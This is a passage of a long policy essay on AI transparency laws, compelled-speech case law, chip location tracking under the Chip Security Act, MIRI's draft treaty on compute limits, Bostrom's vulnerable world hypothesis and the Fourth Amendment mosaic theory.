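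The EU's rules are stricter, at least as written. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need, protect it against intrusion, and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. EU data protection law also applies to names and conversations. The Commission may still share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it.

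### The position in late 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models during the first year the duties applied. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can request access to the model through the developer's programming interface, or access to the source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The American penalties are smaller, at up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

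In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, including any that might compel disclosure in violation of the First Amendment. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state rules. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review. An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself, but Congress can, and so can an agency if Congress has given it the authority.

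If a federal law or guidance document sets an equivalent or stricter standard for incident reports, officials in California and New York can let developers follow it instead of the state's rules. New York would still require a copy of each report. In California, a developer could satisfy the state's incident rules by reporting only to the federal government, and federal rules would determine who can see the report.

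In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom gave a working group two months to suggest how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. Anthropic's reply, described in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), called for outside auditors to work inside leading developers, paid from a state-run fund. It also called for independent evaluators to report risks to the attorney general, who could then ask a court to pause a model. OpenAI supported the auditors but not the court orders. Auditors working inside a company could check far more than a written summary reveals, but they could also see far more about staff and users, so any such law should specify which logs they may open.

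### When a government may compel a company to speak

A developer that objects to these reports will probably invoke the First Amendment. Courts judge most laws that force people to speak under *strict scrutiny*, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The government usually loses under this test, but courts are much more lenient about laws that require factual statements in commerce.

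The lenient rule comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients injured by a contraceptive device would owe no legal fees if they lost, but he didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. It held that a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement reasonably relates to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

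In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court declined to apply that rule to a California law. The law required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. The Court ruled 5–4 that the clinics would probably win. The rule did not apply because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject.

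*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to AI. California required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that these reports went beyond commercial facts because they made a company express a view on contested political questions. It applied strict scrutiny and held that X, formerly Twitter, would probably win. California later settled and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

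In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) applies this distinction to cloud companies. She expects courts to uphold requirements to report names, payment details, or the time and size of a training run. She is more doubtful about requiring a provider to judge whether a customer's model could help with malicious activity, because the provider would be guessing. Requiring providers to build new tools for inspecting encrypted data would raise the further objection that the government was compelling them to write code.

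The same distinction is harder to apply to developers, who know their own models well. The compute used, the release date and the date of an incident are plainly facts. An assessment of catastrophic risk is partly a judgment, but the developer chooses its own method and writes its own conclusion. Requiring such an assessment is much less intrusive than making a clinic post the state's message. The risk lies in enforcement, because both states penalize materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith helps, but an attorney general who disliked a company's optimism could still investigate the company.

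*Zauderer* is also an awkward fit for reports that only officials read, because those reports don't inform customers. A state would do better to defend them as ordinary regulatory filings, like the compliance reports the Supreme Court upheld in *Morton Salt*.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The first major test of an AI transparency law concerns a different California statute, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law in December 2025. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law modest on its face but thinks the case is worth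 following for the constitutional arguments it previews.

xAI's complaint centers on trade secrets. The company called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that gives competitors a roadmap, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. xAI argued that the law compels speech, is too vague to obey, and breaches the Fifth Amendment because forced publication takes its property without compensation.

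Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of the ruling. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models, and he found no sign that California wanted to influence the output of xAI's models. He applied the *Central Hudson* test, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. He chose it over the more lenient *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning under *Central Hudson* but had not shown that it was likely to win.

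xAI's case was weak partly because of its evidence. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticizing the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". A developer that identified a particular secret and showed how a summary would reveal it might do better.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that xAI wants strict scrutiny and says even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that xAI has not named one specific secret it would have to publish. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand such information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remains in force.

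The appeal has divided people who care about free speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* supports California, arguing that the companies should not decide what the public learns about their systems. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined, also supports the state.

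A ruling for xAI would not automatically defeat SB 53 or RAISE. Both laws let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. The right to redact answers much of the trade-secret objection to the public documents. The confidential reports have no redaction clause, so their protection depends on how well the state guards them.

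The Ninth Circuit also treated facts and forecasts differently in a case on climate reporting. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court let California require figures on companies' own emissions and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked required reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. An AI developer's compute total resembles the figures the court allowed, while its estimate of catastrophic risk looks more like the blocked reports on financial risk.

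### Lists of names

The fourth Supreme Court case matters most for the people named in the file. California used to require charities that raised money in the state to give the attorney general the names and addresses of their major donors, which the state said it needed to detect fraud. Two conservative charities sued, fearing that donors would face harassment if their names became public.

The evidence weakened California's case. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, but the trial judge found no concrete case where having a donor list before an investigation began had helped investigators. The state had promised to keep the lists confidential, but the charities found nearly 2,000 of them on the attorney general's public website.

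In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down, for every charity, California's requirement that charities report their major donors to the state. Under *exacting scrutiny*, a compelled disclosure that burdens freedom of association must bear a substantial relation to a sufficiently important interest and be narrowly tailored to it. The state could have requested a donor list when it suspected a particular charity, and convenience did not justify collecting every list in advance. The Court added that disclosure can deter people from associating even when only the government sees their names. Justice Sotomayor dissented, objecting that most donors had shown no such burden.

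An incident report differs from those donor lists because developers file it only after something goes wrong. Developers must file the quarterly risk summaries even when no one suspects them of wrongdoing, but the summaries need not name anyone. New York's list of owners is closest in form to the donor lists, since every private developer above the threshold must file it whether or not officials have a use for it. Still, someone who buys 5% of a company has a weaker claim to freedom of association than someone who supports a political cause.

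The precedent would apply much more strongly if a state began collecting the names of outside testers or of members of volunteer groups that build open models. Some of those people criticize AI companies or the government and might stay away if joining put them on an official list. The state would have to explain why it could not wait until after an incident to ask for the names.

### Few companies, many people

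Supporters of these laws can answer that privacy is the wrong objection. Very few companies have trained a model using $10^{26}$ operations and earn over $500 million a year. They employ lawyers, can afford the paperwork and sell products that may endanger the public. The Supreme Court said in *Morton Salt* that corporations "can claim no equality with individuals in the enjoyment of a right to privacy".

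That is a good answer for safety frameworks, compute totals and test results. A company that dislikes publishing them has a commercial interest at stake, which redaction usually protects. It is a weaker answer for incident files, because the same few companies hold the conversations of hundreds of millions of people. Those users have no say in what a developer sends to the state, and none of the three laws requires anyone to tell users that a report quotes them.

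More companies may also have to file reports in the future. The Commission can designate a model below the EU threshold as a systemic risk. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53, and according to the law's findings, smaller developers may one day need regulation. New York's office can consider adding reporting requirements by regulation, without new legislation.

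## Tracking chips, registering small clusters and watching researchers

Reporting laws only work on companies officials already know about. To find an undeclared project, a government has to look for the chips the project would use or the people who could build it. The US Chip Security Act would track chips sold abroad. A draft treaty to halt superintelligence would go further, requiring registration of clusters of as few as 17 chips and restricting research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that some technologies could justify watching everyone.

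### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025 to catch AI chips smuggled into China. It applies only to chips that leave the United States. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies the covered chips by two export-control classes, 3A090 and 4A090. These classes depend largely on performance and have included a few top gaming cards, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090. Companies own nearly all the covered chips, but unless the final text exempts such gaming cards, the bill would also cover some owned by individuals abroad.

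*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip. Commerce could accept on-site audits, a company's own attestation or a location signal. An auditor sees the premises on the day of the visit, and an attestation reveals only what the company writes, but a location signal can keep producing records for as long as the chip runs.

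The signal works by timing a reply. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which answers with its authenticated identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance:

$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}$$

Here $d$ is the distance, $t$ is the time for the round trip, and $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur and a landmark in Singapore gets its reply after 5 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 750 kilometers from Singapore, which rules out China. It is probably much closer, because signals travel more slowly in cables and equipment adds delay. A late reply only increases the maximum possible distance, as the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI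 Chip Smuggling?*, supporters prefer this method to GPS because GPS is easier to fake and often can't reach inside a data center.

### What the signal reveals

The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, says the signal can locate a chip to within about 50 miles. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either is accurate enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in. The signal also contains none of the data that the chip is processing.

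Repeated signals do produce a log, though. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* notes that the technology can show when a chip is in use as well as where. The log reveals much more once someone links it to a customer's name.

The House committee's version would require companies to tell Commerce when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still outside forbidden territory, or when there is evidence of tampering. Under that duty alone, officials would learn only about suspicious chips. But section 6(c) would also allow a central record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman, who wants a stricter law, would make that record compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty.

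The Center for AI Safety says that location signals protect privacy "without enabling government surveillance". That is a reasonable description of the signal, but not of a central register of end users, which would cover every chip. American investigators already have a narrower method that begins with suspicion about a particular shipment. According to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, they have hidden trackers in selected shipments under investigation.

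### Is it feasible, and is it safe?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had responded in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it. Foster's account is plausible because Nvidia says its chips can already gather the necessary data, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

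The security objection is more serious. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in an August 2025 blog post that backdoors and kill switches in chips would be a gift to hackers. Critics of location checks also cite the Clipper Chip, a 1990s proposal for encryption hardware that the US government could unlock. Hoefer, in *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage*, predicts that the checks would create new vulnerabilities and high costs for American firms and have little effect on smuggling. There is also a commercial risk. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over claims that its chips contained location tracking and remote shutdown.

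The bill's supporters reply that software under the owner's control can answer location signals without any hidden access. They also cite a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or geofencing (limits on what a chip can do outside a permitted area). The clause stops Commerce from basing such a requirement on this Act, but another law could still impose one. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, raised the possibility that regulators might one day lock or slow down chips in forbidden places. Foster plans a bill next year that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect, so location tracking would become a way to control who may use the chip.

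CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is the most careful assessment. It concludes that location checks are affordable, though not cheap, and would help enforcement by generating leads. It also warns that they have significant shortcomings, which policymakers have neglected. CSET recommends following up the leads with physical inspections and having a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. The third party could also help privacy if it kept the full log and passed on only the exceptions.

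### Into the defense bill

Congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defense authorization act. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on December 3, 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of December 4, the leaders had not released the text and Congress had not voted on it. Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for more than half a century, so some version will probably become law. Faisal describes a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which would let Commerce choose the method. That choice will matter less for privacy than whether the end-user register survives.

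Nvidia has started tracking its chips without waiting for the law to require it. On November 30 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for showing where each chip is. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that its records are used in Commerce Department audits. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Nvidia also requires these companies to hand over customer lists before it allocates any chips.

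Nvidia may therefore soon hold both the locations of the chips and the names of the people renting them. The Fourth Amendment restrains governments, so it doesn't limit what Nvidia demands from its customers. A statute could at least set rules for what Nvidia may share.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that no company could stop smuggling alone and promised to share information with the government.

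### A treaty that starts at 17 chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, believes that building AI much smarter than humans with anything like current methods would probably lead to human extinction. In November 2025, four of its researchers published a draft treaty to prevent this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that could halt progress toward such systems for decades. The researchers acknowledge that neither government is willing to sign it today.

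The draft would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need advance written approval, given at the training site by inspectors from both the United States and China, and the developer would have to report all its training code and data. Runs below $10^{22}$ FLOP would need no permission.

Hardware limits would back up the training limits. Any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s would count as a "covered chip cluster", which could operate only in a declared and monitored facility. Within 120 days, each country would give the coalition's technical body a register of these clusters, with their locations, chip types, quantities, connections and, where available, serial numbers. The country would then update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips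 would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

This goes beyond registration, because owners could no longer keep a covered cluster in an ordinary office or laboratory. Countries might also have to move their chips into fewer buildings if inspectors could not monitor every site. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use in exchange for compensation.

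Finding undeclared chips would require intelligence agencies and police to combine sales records, mandatory reports, power consumption data, whistleblower tips and other sources. Each source is fairly ordinary, but together they would show who owns computing equipment across whole countries, including equipment that turned out to be below the limit.

### Who would fall under the threshold

Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100s so that it would rarely affect individuals, and most people would fall below it. Sixteen H100s cost about \$500,000 in 2025, or roughly \$31,000 each. The draft's formula counts an RTX 4090 gaming card as about a third of an H100, so a hobbyist would need about 48 of them to reach the limit.

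Universities and small companies would easily reach the limit. Manufacturers usually sell H100s in servers of eight, so a third server in the same building would create a covered cluster. One server is enough with newer chips such as Nvidia's B200, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a standard server with eight of them counts as about 18 H100s. Princeton University announced a cluster of 300 H100s for its researchers in 2024, nearly 19 times the limit.

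The memory limit could even cover desktop computers. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes, shared between its processor and graphics chip, for just under \$10,000. Three of these would exceed the limit for less than \$30,000 if shared memory counts. The draft's definition of AI chips may include hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI, so the draft would need an explicit rule on whether shared memory counts.

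Epoch AI estimated that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents around the start of 2026. The five largest owners held 71%, which leaves over 4 million. Nobody has counted the clusters these are in, but there would be roughly 4,000 or more if they averaged 1,000 H100-equivalents each, and 40,000 or more if they averaged 100. Either figure is far larger than the handful of developers that California and New York regulate.

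People who rent chips would fall under the rules after spending much less. Sixteen H100s running at full speed take about a week to perform $10^{22}$ operations. At \$2 to \$3 per chip hour, such a run costs between about \$6,000 and \$17,000, depending on how efficiently it uses the chips. A graduate student with a modest grant could afford that, and would then have to show government inspectors her code and data. A run at the $10^{24}$ limit costs a hundred times as much, roughly \$600,000 to \$1.7 million, which many start-ups could afford.

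Under the draft, the technical body's staff would get supervised access to data, with logs and safeguards against copying, and inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of the building. Scher and colleagues wrote these limits to protect personal details, health records and trade secrets. The limits might stop an inspector from leaving with a hospital's files, but they would not stop him from reading them during the inspection.

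### Restricting research

Limits on chips would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware. The draft would therefore restrict research that makes general AI more capable or makes the treaty harder to verify. Approved training runs could use only techniques on an official list. The draft would make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

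Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence gathering. The draft favors "non-invasive measures", but intelligence agencies could hardly monitor these people without knowing who they are, where they work and who they work with. This is the first of the proposals under which governments would watch people because of what they know, whether or not they own a chip or have trained a model.

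In the United States, such a system would face strong First Amendment objections. The closest precedent is nuclear secrecy. In 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, though its author had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the ban. AI research would be harder to keep secret, since much of it is already public and companies around the world use it. Opponents would also object that a compulsory list of researchers can discourage people from associating, the same argument that defeated California's donor lists.

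### Falling training costs and wider monitoring

Scher and colleagues regret having to limit research, but their reason for doing so is also a reason to worry about every compute threshold. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep catching equally capable models, a regulator would have to divide its threshold by three each year too. After $n$ years, the 16-chip limit would become

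$$\frac{16}{3^n} \text{ H100-equivalents.}$$

| Years from now | Equivalent limit, in H100s | Cost at 2025 chip prices | Who might own that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | \$500,000 | A university department or start-up |
| 1 | 5.3 | \$170,000 | A research group |
| 2 | 1.8 | \$56,000 | A small business |
| 3 | 0.6 | \$19,000 | A professional with a powerful workstation |
| 4 | 0.2 | \$6,000 | Someone with a good gaming computer |

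A computer with a single RTX 4090 would cross the line about halfway through the fourth year. Accounting for cheaper hardware, which the table leaves out, would bring the dates forward. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold. Scher and colleagues accept that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, but they doubt anyone could monitor these machines and think it would be wrong to try.

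They propose slowing the trend by restricting research, so that the limit on chips can stay where it is. A government that rejected both research limits and the monitoring of home computers would have to accept that the treaty would gradually stop working.

Whether a threshold has to fall depends on its purpose, however. If a law is meant to cover only the most advanced developers, its threshold can stay the same or even rise, because those developers keep using more compute. But a law meant to prevent anyone from obtaining a particular dangerous ability needs a threshold that falls as that ability takes less compute to develop. California's threshold could stay at $10^{26}$ FLOP for years if the goal is to cover the most advanced developers, but it would need to fall to $10^{24}$ in a little over four years to keep restricting a dangerous ability.

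### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom, then at Oxford, considered the extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but a black one would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

His best-known example is "easy nukes". A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of metal, some glass and an electric current. From there the argument runs as follows:

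1. Once the method is known, millions of people can kill a city's population with ordinary materials.
2. In any large population, a few people will want to, whether from ideology, hatred or madness.
3. Punishment comes too late for the victims, and some attackers don't fear it.
4. The state must therefore stop nearly every attempt before it succeeds.
5. Since the materials are everywhere, it can do so only by watching nearly everyone.

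Bostrom calls the last two steps "preventive policing". He imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer to suspicious behavior. As protections, the software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation, and people and machines monitor the officers for abuse.

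He doesn't recommend building this now. He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states can do little preventive policing, the world has little capacity for joint government, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

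Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim to know that it is true. In his view, the strength of the case for comprehensive surveillance depends on how probable the hypothesis is, and people must weigh that case against the harm such a system could do. Preventive policing would not be enough where states are the danger, so he also discusses global governance.

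The argument is valid for easy nukes, but most dangerous technologies have a bottleneck. Real bombs need fissile material, so inspectors can monitor enrichment plants instead of private homes. MIRI's treaty treats AI chips as a similar bottleneck. If a small, cheap computer could one day train a system able to kill millions, that bottleneck would disappear and AI would begin to resemble Bostrom's example. Even then, a person planning to release a pathogen would need a laboratory and biological materials. Controls on those would affect far fewer people than monitoring everyone's computer.

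### Power, abuse and the case for resilience

Bostrom himself warns that intense surveillance could help a despotic government survive a rebellion, or help an intolerant majority punish unusual lifestyles and beliefs. Blurred faces and supervised officers offer little protection if the supervisors abuse the system. A mistake might also be permanent, because a government able to stop every bomb plot could probably also prevent anyone from replacing it.

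Scher and colleagues admit that centralizing chips, monitoring training and tracking researchers could serve authoritarian ends, but they think the current course is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest multilateral control, narrow legal authority and transparency as safeguards, and note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of its own people.

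The comparison with a private superintelligence matters to anyone who thinks one is likely soon. The existing surveillance offers little reassurance, because critics of the treaty already object to much of it. Under multilateral control, the United States and China would each hold a veto, and officials of a one-party state would inspect code and data inside American laboratories. The head of the technical body could lower the thresholds for 30 days without prior approval if delay posed a security risk. That speed might be necessary in an emergency, but it could bring thousands of people under monitoring overnight.

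In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the strategy behind such treaties. They call it nonproliferation, their term for any policy that tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that governments can't enforce it for long, because the necessary knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would need increasingly drastic measures. They also argue that it would leave the world dependent on a few companies and models, so that one flaw or theft could do enormous damage.

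They favor resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm wherever it comes from. Their proposals include early-warning systems, legal protection for researchers, and help for defenders, such as software companies, to adopt AI. They also support transparency rules, incident reports and whistleblower protection. This approach would still involve collecting some records, but mostly from developers and about harm that has occurred, so it would not need records of who owns a server.

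Scher and colleagues reply that defense may not keep up. Some weapons, possibly including biological ones, are much easier to use than to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may have AI that can find weaknesses before anyone has fixed them. Scher and colleagues expect at least one new technology to be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against.

The central disagreement is whether society would survive its first serious failure. Resilience works by learning from failures, so it suits fraud, most cyberattacks and other harms that leave time to recover. It offers much less against an event that kills a large part of humanity. But the two sides dispute the probability of such an event, and the more intrusive the monitoring, the stronger the evidence for that probability should be. The existing evidence of smuggling is enough to justify chips that answer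 a location signal. Questioning researchers about their ideas, or watching people at home, would need far better evidence than expert estimates that vary so widely.

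## The mosaic theory from Maynard to Carpenter, and the case against it

Export files, incident reports and chip registers each show officials a small part of someone's work. American courts have usually judged such records one at a time, but under the mosaic theory they would consider them together.

### The government's own argument

US officials were the first to use the mosaic theory, and they used it to keep documents secret. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but agencies refused some requests, arguing that a page harmless by itself could reveal sensitive information to a foreign intelligence service that already had the other pages.

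The Supreme Court accepted a version of this in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Between 1953 and 1966 the CIA had paid for MKULTRA, research on brainwashing and interrogation that was largely contracted out to universities and research foundations. In 1977 a lawyer and a doctor asked for the names of the researchers and their institutions. The Court held that the CIA could withhold the researchers' names as intelligence sources. It could also withhold the institutions' names, because an observer who knew about the project might work out from a university's name who had done the research there.

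David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, examined such cases in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). He thought the theory was essentially valid, since intelligence services work by combining scraps of information. But agencies had used it more aggressively after the September 2001 attacks, and judges had deferred to claims that nobody could disprove. An agency can claim that almost any document could help an enemy who later finds the right information to combine with it. Pozen wanted judges to examine these claims more closely. The same worry applies to privacy, because a defendant can make a similar claim about almost any record the police hold.

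The government had nevertheless committed itself to the view that a collection can reveal more than its parts. It relied on that view again in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), when journalists requested an FBI rap sheet, a compiled list of a person's arrests and convictions. Much of the information was already public but scattered across courthouses and police stations. The Supreme Court let the FBI refuse because "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse" threatened privacy more than the scattered records did.

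### Twenty-eight days in a Jeep

The privacy version of the theory began with a drug case. Antoine Jones owned a nightclub in Washington, D.C., and Lawrence Maynard managed it. In 2004 investigators began to suspect them of running a cocaine ring. As Kerr (2012) recounts in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, agents got a warrant to put a GPS tracker on the Jeep that Jones drove. The warrant required them to install the device within ten days and inside the District, but they installed it on the eleventh day, in Maryland.

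The tracker followed the Jeep for 28 days. It was accurate to within 50 to 100 feet, sent a position every seven seconds while the car was moving, and produced more than 2,000 pages of data. The data helped connect Jones to a house where police found 97 kilograms of cocaine and $850,000 in cash.

An earlier Supreme Court ruling, *United States v. Knotts* (1983), seemed to allow this. Police had used a radio beeper to follow a car, and the Court held that a driver has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements on public roads.

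The federal appeals court in Washington distinguished that case in *United States v. Maynard* (2010). Judge Douglas Ginsburg reasoned that a stranger might see any one of Jones's journeys, but the chance of the stranger seeing a whole month of them was "essentially nil". A month of travel also reveals habits that a single trip can't. He wrote that a woman's visit to a gynecologist tells an observer little, but that the observer learns much more if she goes to a baby supply store a few weeks later. Ginsburg cited *Sims*, so he was using the government's argument for secrecy against the government.

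The court refused to rehear the case. Judge David Sentelle dissented, arguing that Jones had no expectation of privacy on any single trip and that "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero".

The Supreme Court reviewed the case as *United States v. Jones* (2012) and agreed unanimously that the tracking was a search. Justice Scalia's majority opinion rested on the agents' trespass in attaching a device to someone's car, so it did not need the mosaic theory. But five justices wrote or joined separate opinions that came close to adopting the theory.

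Justice Alito, writing for four of them, accepted short-term tracking on public streets. But he thought people did not expect the police, when investigating most crimes, to record a car's every movement for weeks. He didn't say when the tracking became a search, only that "the line was surely crossed before the 4-week mark". Justice Sotomayor asked whether people expect the government to collect and combine records of their movements so that it can learn their politics, religion and sexual habits "more or less at will". The FBI's general counsel soon told a law school audience that these opinions were causing turmoil inside the Bureau.

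### Carpenter and the phone company's records

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), there was no trespass because the police got their information from phone companies, which log a cell phone's regular connections to nearby towers. Investigators suspected Timothy Carpenter of taking part in a series of store robberies and obtained his records with court orders that required less evidence than a warrant would. One company supplied 127 days of records, and another, Sprint, supplied two of the seven days requested.

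The records contained 12,898 location points, about 101 a day. Each point placed the phone within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles, which is much less precise than GPS.

The Court ruled 5–4 that obtaining the records was a search. Chief Justice Roberts gave three main reasons. Location records are deeply revealing. They cover nearly everyone, and companies kept them for up to five years, so police could look back at the movements of people whom nobody had suspected at the time. Phones also create them automatically, so a customer can avoid leaving them only by disconnecting the phone. Roberts therefore declined to apply the third-party doctrine, although he left *Smith* and *Miller* in place.

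He also did not say how much data is too much. In a footnote, he wrote that seven days of records were enough, without deciding whether a shorter period would be. The Court did not rule on live tracking or on "tower dumps", which list every phone that connected to a particular tower in a given period. It said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras.

### Revealing more and deserving more protection

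Arguments about the mosaic theory often mix a claim about information with a claim about law. The claim about information is that a collection reveals more than its parts, which is plainly true. Suppose an investigator wants to identify one of a university's 10,000 employees. A payment record fits one employee in a hundred, which leaves 100 people. A login record also fits one in a hundred. If the two are unrelated, the number of people who fit both is about

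$$10{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = 1.$$

Neither record identifies the employee, but the two together probably do. Sentelle's sum therefore does not accurately describe what investigators learn. But he was writing about legal protection, and a record can be very useful to the police without being legally protected.

The mosaic theory holds that courts should treat the whole collection of information as one government act and ask whether that act is a search. This doesn't follow from the fact that combined information reveals more than each piece alone. Detectives have always combined clues, and Kerr points out that courts used to regard this as good police work. Police also rely on it to gather enough evidence for a warrant.

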